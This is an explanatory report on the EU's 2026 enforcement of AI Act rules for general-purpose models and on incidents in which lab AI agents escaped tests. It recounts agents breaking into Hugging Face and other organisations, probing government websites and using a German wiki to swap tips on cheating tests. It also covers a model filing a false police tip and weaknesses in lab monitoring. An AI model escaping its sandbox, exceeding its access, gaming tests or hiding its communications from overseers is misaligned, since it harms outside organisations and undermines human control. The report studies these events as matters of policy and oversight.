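The European Union gave its regulator much stronger powers over labs than California or New York gave theirs. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to a lab's most advanced models, keep a model off the European market and fine its developer. By early December it had used these powers mainly to ask questions.

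### What the AI Act requires

The 12 members of the European Parliament who cited the pause letter in April 2023 wanted the EU's draft AI Act to cover powerful general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Later that year, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead, but the Act that became law in August 2024 covers these models.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. They must test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the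 EU AI Act*. The AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025), it planned to rely in the meantime on alerts from a panel of independent scientists. The panel had no members for the first ten months of that year, until the Commission announced all 60 on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026).

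### How outsiders shaped the code

The Act doesn't specify how a lab should test a model or how much risk is too much. Legislators left these details to a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply.

The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting but had 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs write the code, including Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline set by the Act.

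Safety researchers outside the labs wanted independent experts to test the most capable models, so that labs would not be the only judges of their own work. The chairs' first draft of the code required companies to enable such assessments where appropriate. By the third draft, companies had to obtain them before release, with some exceptions. The final text still requires outside evaluators, but a company can do without them if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. The second exception depends on who counts as qualified. The AI Office held a workshop on that question and published the results in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

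Rights groups wanted companies to assess whether their models could cause large-scale discrimination. The first two drafts of the code listed this among the main systemic risks. In the third, the chairs moved it to a list of risks that companies should consider, and several legislators who had negotiated the Act objected. The final code requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Companies must consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for other risks, but they have more freedom to conclude that those threats are not systemic.

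Industry wanted a shorter list of systemic risks, but the chairs also had a legal reason to cut it. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and discrimination is not specific to them because much simpler software can also discriminate. Either reason could have led the chairs to make the same change, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered.

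Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor corporate lobbying, complained in April 2025 that model developers had attended separate workshops with the chairs while most other participants had far fewer chances to speak. The Commission had some reason to consult the companies that would have to carry out the rules, but such meetings also give labs their best chance to present an inconvenient rule as an impossible one. The chairs did keep the costly requirement for outside testing. This is evidence against capture, though only modest evidence because some labs already partly met the requirement. Lobbying is more likely to have affected the exceptions to it.

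### Pressure to delay, and who signed

The US government also opposed the rules. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and in April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the code. On 3 July more than 40 European executives, including the heads of Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. A Commission spokesperson replied the next day that there would be no pause and no grace period. The chairs' final text came out on 10 July.

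By 1 August 26 companies had signed the full code or part of it. No leading Chinese developer was among them.

| Company | Decision in July 2025 | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | The code advances transparency, safety and accountability |
| Google | Signed | The Act and the code could still slow AI in Europe |
| Mistral | Signed | Its chief executive had asked for a delay a week earlier |
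| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | It supports AI safety, but the copyright rules are an overreach |
| Meta | Refused | The code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the Act |

Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed.

Signing the code gave a company a simpler way to prove it was following the AI Act. The Commission said it would focus on whether signatories kept to the code, and that during the first year it would treat those who fell short as acting in good faith. It can also take a company's commitments into account when setting a fine. Companies that refused to sign still had to obey the Act, but they had to find their own way to prove they were doing so and could expect more questions.

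xAI accepted the chapter that probably cost it less, since the safety chapter mostly asked for the framework and tests it had already promised in Seoul. The copyright chapter dealt with how developers collect training data, over which rights holders were already suing AI companies. Meta is harder to explain, since it had published a safety framework in February and would be bound by the law anyway. It may have believed its legal argument, or it may have expected American pressure to weaken the Act before anyone could enforce it.

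Signatories also accepted some duties whose meaning was still unclear. Under the code's eighth commitment, a company must divide responsibility for risk among its staff, give those people enough money and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission did not publish its legal analysis of how to interpret the commitment, which includes a checklist, until October 2026 (*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*).

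### Which deadlines moved

In September 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, opposed delaying the Act but stressed that technical standards had to be ready, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. The standards were late, and two months later the Commission itself proposed a delay in a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The result, which Botmonster Tech's *EU AI Act rules and deadlines for developers in 2026* (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744, became law in July 2026.

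| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The executives therefore got a delay of 12 to 16 months for the high-risk rules, which affect thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers, but no delay for the model rules, which mostly affect a few American labs. This was partly because the high-risk rules depend on standards that were late, while the model rules have the code instead. But delaying the high-risk rules also helped many more European companies than delaying the model rules would have.

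### What the Commission can do to a lab

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted less than two weeks before enforcement began, sets out how a case would proceed.

The Commission can order a lab to provide access to a model so that the Commission or outside experts can evaluate it. The order can cover the source code, the model weights, the computers that run the model and every level of access the lab's own employees have. The Commission can also make the lab switch off any logs that would record what the evaluators do.

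If the Commission is considering a fine, it opens formal proceedings. It must send the lab its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The maximum fine under the model rules is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The 7% maximum given in *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, is the Act's limit for banned uses of AI, such as harmful manipulation.

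In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if it finds on first examination that the developer has broken the law and that there is a risk of serious damage. It can also demand information and evaluate models without opening proceedings, so opening them would add little to its power to investigate. The main effect would be that the lab and its investors learned a fine was possible.

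### From talks to formal requests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations. Herbosch (2026) recounts in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI also reported its incident to the AI Office. Reuters reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) that the Commission was already discussing the incidents with both companies by 1 August, the day before its powers took effect.

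Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported that the Commission first used those powers in late August. It sent more than 30 companies questions about their safety and security measures. It left out some developers because it had recently been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). At that stage, a lab could apparently avoid a formal demand by cooperating.

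OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the Commission wanted to know whether labs ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

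In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December neither investigation had opened.

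### Is testing exempt?

Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, quotes the Act as exempting "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. The agents escaped during tests, so the Commission may have no case if the exemption also covers what they did next.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that legislators had never foreseen agents escaping from tests. An anonymous Commission official replied that the Commission would not police the testing phase, but that the Act became enforceable once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*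 (2026).

The comparison makes intuitive sense, but it would make a lab's legal duty depend partly on luck. Suppose two labs run the same test with the same weak barriers, and both agents escape. One breaks into a company with European customers and the other into a company without any. On the official's account, only the first lab can be punished, although both labs were equally careless.

The Act's wording helps the Commission somewhat, because the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether that exclusion covers a test that reached the real world by accident, as MLex (2026) reported in September. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could instead show a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument avoids the problem of luck, because the lab's mistake comes before the escape, but it brings the Commission further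 into the activity that the Act exempts.

A third argument is that a lab may be using a model internally rather than just testing it. OpenAI found in its technical report that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. The law firm Weil takes the narrower view that purely internal use is generally outside the Act, unless the model is essential to a product or service or affects individuals' rights. A model that helps a lab build its next product might count as essential to that product, but a court would have to decide.

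Virkkunen told Reuters on 9 October that the Act covers a model's entire life cycle, going further than the anonymous official who spoke to Euronews. Neither statement settles the matter. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that even the Commission's published guidelines on these models are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Legislators could rewrite the exemption, and some were discussing this by September, but they would have to reopen a law they had amended only in July.

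### Fear of falling behind, or the need to prove the law works

By one account, the Commission is reluctant to enforce the Act because it fears that Europe will fall further behind the United States and China. In September 2026 the New York Times found, after more than 20 interviews, that worries about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to tighten regulation, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also promotes the industry it regulates. In October 2025 Virkkunen announced an initiative to speed up European work on very advanced AI (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*).

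On the other account, the Commission needs to show that its law works. The AI Office is new, and the Hugging Face break-in came just before the office gained its powers. If the office did nothing, critics could say that the world's best-known AI law was useless in the kind of emergency it was written for. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, had already complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. Carpenter's work on the FDA suggests that an agency with the power to block products will respond to this kind of threat to its reputation.

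The Commission's handling of the research exemption is the best evidence for choosing between the two. It defended a contestable reading of the Act, at the risk of losing in court and annoying Washington. If it had wanted a reason to leave the labs alone, it could have said that the incidents happened in testing and that it therefore had no power to act, and several lawyers would have agreed. The Commission also kept the dates for the model rules when it postponed others, and sent its first requests within four weeks of getting the power to do so.

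Fear of falling behind better explains the earlier delay to the high-risk rules, whose costs fall largely on European businesses. Strict treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic costs those businesses much less, at least while they can still buy the models. The incidents also matter. The Commission's August requests followed several weeks of bad news about AI security, and nobody knows whether it would have been as active that summer without the incidents.

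The slow pace since August could support either account, but it may simply be due to a shortage of staff. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and they are responsible for every advanced model sold in the EU. Two of the most valuable companies in the field can hire more than 40 lawyers for a single case.

Staffing also limits how far the Commission can meet campaigners' current demands. In November The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three groups that work on AI policy, published an open letter with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. The formal investigations reported in December would be a step towards this, but the letter probably had little to do with them, because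 the Commission had been pursuing both companies since the summer. The signatories also asked the EU to build the capacity to check what labs report about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend largely on the companies' own declarations. The Commission already has the legal power to do much of that checking, but it would need many more engineers.

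## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

The break-ins that prompted the European Commission's questions began in the labs' own tests of AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, including emails from two employees to executives and signs of trouble that other staff noticed in May and June.

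| Date in 2026 | Type | Event at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Warning | Two employees email executives about poor monitoring of tests |
| Late May | Warning | A team notices agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Warning | Staff trace a security alert to a test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Warning | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system |
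| 11–13 July | Incident | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–21 July | Response | OpenAI stops the tests, traces the break-in to its agents and discloses it |
| 7 August | Response | OpenAI delays Astra, an unreleased model |
| 18 August | Response | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 26 August | Response | OpenAI publishes a technical report |
| 25 September | Incident and response | OpenAI discloses incidents on government websites and pauses training again |

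### What OpenAI knew before the break-in

OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that it could have responded earlier. After the alert on 27 June, on-call staff linked the suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking ability but advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were using the internet again.

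The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating with one another, although another team had seen some of it in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes part of the slow response to this gap in their knowledge.

The staff emails reached executives, who answered that the release schedule took priority, so the response to them is harder to explain as a failure of communication. The two employees said in the New York Times investigation of 29 September, which Business Standard carried, that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards.

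OpenAI has since promised rules on which model behaviour staff must escalate and who can pause a test. These rules should help when a warning gets lost between teams, but less so when executives receive the warning and decide that the release date matters more.

OpenAI's findings support the two employees' main complaint. Before July, the company mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every test in which models used tools. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, and the specific measures the employees requested aren't public, so it's unclear whether granting their request would have prevented the break-in.

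Several outside researchers told the Times that OpenAI at first disregarded the flaws they reported. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took every safety concern seriously, had internal channels for reporting concerns and acted promptly when outside researchers reported flaws. He added that the company needed to improve faster and had already slowed some development, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the investigation. Employees said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. The published accounts don't show which executives answered the emails.

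David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and supervised safety reports for 12 model releases. He resigned and wrote in The Atlantic in October that the company hurried from one launch to the next without enough caution, according to 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026). Few people were better placed to see how safety work fitted into a launch, though a departing employee may have grievances.

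### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI's first steps after the break-in targeted mostly the tests and the model responsible. It blocked the hacking test on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage. It had never planned to release that model. It also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then allowed some of this again under tighter controls.

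On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, the highest in its safety framework. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The company delayed the model's release and told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then announced the pause on 18 August. The company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, but it did not give the start and end dates. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, with no restart date, and many Astra workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

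Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did other research and product work. OpenAI said this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

The pause and the new safeguards still used computing power and delayed research. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checked. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that outside experts put the computing cost of investigating the break-in at $4 million to $15 million. The research delays may have cost more, but OpenAI published no figure for them.

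Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue without slowing down, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. OpenAI slowed down while its closest rival kept going, which is unlikely under the racing models. But two weeks is a short time, and OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, about a month after delaying it, according to Fortune (2026), so this is much weaker evidence against those models than a pause of many months would have been.

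The second pause came on Friday 25 September. OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Hours later it said it had paused training of its latest models, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

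OpenAI set no length for this pause, and its statement was less specific about which work would continue than the August one. It also decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). The cost of that decision to OpenAI depends on how soon it could offer customers a replacement.

### Who disclosed what, and when

OpenAI (2026) published its first account of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, one day after it found evidence that its agents were involved. A week later it added details, including that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. This was fast, but OpenAI had little chance of keeping the break-in secret. Hugging Face had already announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face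 systems, companies say*.

For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki to exchange messages, including tips on cheating in tests. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, and about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. According to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in early September.

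Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which doesn't fully answer the allegation about executives. It said the wiki incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour. It promised to publish its own reporting framework.

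The other labs made their first disclosures after OpenAI did.

| Lab | What it disclosed | Date in 2026 | What had already come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Break-in at Hugging Face | 21 July | Hugging Face's announcement of the attack |
| Anthropic | Access to three outside organisations | 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Meta | Hacking of an outside system | Early August | OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures |
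| OpenAI | Agents' use of the German wiki | Early September | The Reuters report |
| Google | Access to three companies | September | The other three labs' disclosures |
| OpenAI | Unexpected behaviour on government websites | 25 September | Its own earlier incidents |
| Anthropic | Unintended actions on websites, some of them government ones | 9 October | OpenAI's similar disclosure |

ABC News noted in August that only OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed test. In the other cases reported by then, someone had given the model internet access, deliberately or by mistake. Meta blamed an independent testing company for setting up its test wrongly, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). OpenAI also had problems of this kind, disclosing on 4 August that two outside testing partners had found its models acting beyond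 the limits of their tests (OpenAI, 2026). The Indian Express reported Google's case in September.

Anthropic, Meta and Google may have waited to disclose their incidents until OpenAI had taken most of the criticism. Or they may have discovered the incidents only because OpenAI's news prompted them to search their records. The dates fit both explanations, and telling them apart would require knowing when each lab first learned of its own incidents. The labs may also have found it safer to disclose close together because they share a reputation and customers could not then single one out.

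In October, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Haiku 4.5 model had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Anthropic announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal tests. Better monitoring would address only the delay in detection, because a company chooses when to report an incident it has found.

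### State attorneys general and Congress

Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for evidence, in the week of 24 August. Other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). Such a request takes little effort to follow at first, but it makes deleting embarrassing emails later much riskier.

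Alabama's subpoena came about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and two days before its technical report. OpenAI had promised a detailed account from the start, so the subpoena probably didn't prompt the report. Lawyers who knew prosecutors would read the report may still have influenced its wording.

U.S. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Answering was voluntary, and Ryan said the company had refused. When the wiki incident became public, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, which EU law can require. Alex Bores, the co-author of New York's RAISE Act, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately withheld from Congress what it told the EU.

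The comparison favours binding rules, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived. If OpenAI sent it only after Reuters published, the legal duty achieved much less than Bores implied. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out to Nolan that US law had no equivalent duty.

### Did it take an incident?

Many critics concluded that labs act on warnings only after something goes wrong, and much of what happened at OpenAI supports them. The tests continued after the emails, the observations in May and the June alert, and stopped for only two days after the discovery on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal system. After the break-in, OpenAI shut down a model, expanded its monitoring and delayed major training runs.

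OpenAI's protection against spies and leaks followed a similar course. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes staff who had complained to leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. They said, for example, that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many unrelated projects. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. In August 2026, within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security systems.

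OpenAI replied that it invested heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working. It had also restricted access to some sensitive work, and it said the shared code did not include its model weights. These points indicate that the earlier neglect was less complete than the critics suggest, but they don't explain why such a large reassignment happened that August.

The delay to Astra is the best evidence against the claim. OpenAI acted before Astra had caused any known harm outside the company, because its own tests suggested that the model had crossed a threshold in its safety framework. OpenAI had promised in that framework to halt development at that level. It let some Astra training continue under stricter security, so it arguably kept the promise only in part, but the written threshold still led to a costly delay.

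But the decision came 17 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and the company might have been less strict otherwise. In February, it had interpreted an unclear requirement in the same framework in the way that allowed it to release GPT-5.3-Codex. In August, it acted on preliminary evidence that Astra "may" have reached the critical level. The cases are not an exact match, because the critical level involves greater danger and a clearer instruction to stop, but the difference in how OpenAI acted still suggests that the break-in made it more willing to follow its own rules.

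An incident doesn't guarantee a public response either. The wiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June. Researchers found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site, which suggests the company had noticed and shut the agents down. If so, it fixed the immediate problem but told the public nothing for weeks. The government website incidents also happened in the summer, but OpenAI didn't pause training over them until the day it made them public.

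Whether outsiders know about an incident, or are about to find out, therefore seems to matter a great deal. An internal alert could sometimes be enough, since OpenAI began stopping the hacking tests on 19 July, the day before it linked them to the attack on Hugging Face. But staff already knew that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face and had asked the company whether OpenAI's data was affected, so they had good reason to take this alert more seriously than the one in June.

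The break-in did not clearly make OpenAI more welcoming to internal critics. Around the start of October, the company fired three safety employees, who say they were punished for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, as WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports.

### Other explanations for the pauses

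A shortage of computing power could have led OpenAI to postpone its largest training run and present the delay as caution. But a shortage would not explain why the company chose monitoring that used so much more computing power, or why it kept smaller Astra workloads paused until they met the new security standard. OpenAI did keep serving customers while its largest run waited, as one would expect in a shortage. A cautious lab would also have postponed that run, however, because it was the most likely to produce a more dangerous model.

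Investors had reason to worry that another break-in before OpenAI's planned public share sale could bring lawsuits and frighten buyers. But delays could also frighten buyers, and AsiaOne reports that extra security could complicate both OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned share sales. The two companies faced similar financial pressure in August but made opposite public statements about slowing down. Investor pressure may have affected how each company weighed the risks, but it can't by itself explain why only OpenAI paused.

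OpenAI may also have wanted the publicity. Delaying a model because it is too good at hacking also advertises it, and Altman had accused Anthropic of this kind of marketing in April. Ding's disclosure model suggests that such an announcement can also do harm by leading rivals to hurry. Publicity explains the Astra delay fairly well, since OpenAI released the model about a month later. It explains the pause as a whole less well, because OpenAI announced the pause alongside an admission that its agents had attacked another company, and then published a report listing the signs its staff had missed.

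OpenAI attributed the August pause to both the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although it had stopped some model activity immediately after the break-in. Both reasons probably mattered, because the break-in revealed problems with the test environment and Astra made it more dangerous to leave them unfixed.

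The September pause is harder to attribute to a threshold, because OpenAI did not say that a model had reached a new level of risk. Lawmakers and experts were pressing it to slow down, and employees and chief executives across the industry had joined their calls. OpenAI announced the pause within hours of an embarrassing disclosure. Its review may have found something that made further training look unsafe, but until OpenAI publishes the findings, public pressure is the better-supported explanation.

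## The 2026 calls for a slowdown and the White House accord

After the break-ins, some lab leaders began asking for a slowdown. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, although he had not signed the 2023 pause letter. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google's head of AI safety also signed it, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

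### What the employees asked for

The signatories asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that such research might soon accelerate beyond human control, that no company or country could hold back alone without putting itself at a disadvantage, and that the means to hold back together did not yet exist.

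AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given country, or the whole world, build AI above a specified level of capability. Pacing requires a way to check what developers are doing. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* cites research from MIRI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, which found that outsiders can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly if they have enough information about how it ran. In principle, an inspector could use this to check whether a data centre had done the work its owner declared.

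OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter almost immediately, though doing so did not oblige either company to change anything. OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" but, as in February 2023, did not say how anyone would recognise that point. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. The letter was therefore partly the labs' own request to the government.

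The employers' support probably made signing safer. According to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), about three quarters of the first signatories (867 of 1,134) gave their names, whereas every current OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 letter on the right to warn did so anonymously. One count reproduced by thezvi found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. These percentages are rough because the employee numbers come from LinkedIn. The total had grown to 1,324 by early August, according to Willison.

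Nate Soares of MIRI thought the signatories had softened their message too much. The phrase "emerging risks", for instance, could refer either to agents that hack other companies or to machines that replace humanity. He wanted them to say that society might need the option to stop before automated research got out of control. thezvi agreed with him on the substance but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. The 2023 statement on extinction had won lab leaders' signatures in a similar way.

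A reader of thezvi's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on the employees' own managers, but that this one was addressed to a government with little wish to share control of AI with international bodies. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that such letters make it politically easier for officials to act. Events over the following months supported the first reader's view on international cooperation and, to a limited extent, the second reader's view on domestic policy.

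### What the chief executives offered

Amodei went further on 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress now because AI had been helping to build its successors much more effectively since about the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had shown how a misaligned group of models could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

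He still thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers during a pause. By 2026 they had much more to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable argument for changing his mind, and like Gan's model, it assumes that safety researchers make good use of extra time.

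Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed itself to the first.

| Step | Who would have to act | Commitment by mid-September |
|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's | Each lab | Anthropic committed, and OpenAI said it would follow |
| Agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress | Labs in democratic countries, with government help | None |
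| Coordinate with authoritarian states, including China | Governments | None |

The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether a lab was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished products. Amodei saw this as the way to verify any later promise to slow down. An evaluator with that access might have noticed the warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June.

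For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. Governments could most easily agree to ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

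Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier". He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and welcomed federal safety standards. Elon Musk, whose lab xAI is now part of SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right". But Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported no specific offer from Musk and noted that Anthropic was a major customer of his data centres.

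In those statements, none of the three offered to hold back their models' capabilities while rivals continued. OpenAI had paused some training in August and did so again later in September, but it had not promised a lasting slowdown. Amodei wrote that with a coordinated approach, developers would not have to give up commercial advantage or America's lead.

Critics saw self-interest in the call for a slowdown. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate economic power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Limiting everyone's speed could help the leader stay ahead. The racing models also predict that a lab with a comfortable lead will be more willing to slow down, whatever its leaders' motives, so Anthropic's lead doesn't settle whether Amodei was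 sincere. It also doesn't explain Altman's agreement, since Karpf described OpenAI as losing.

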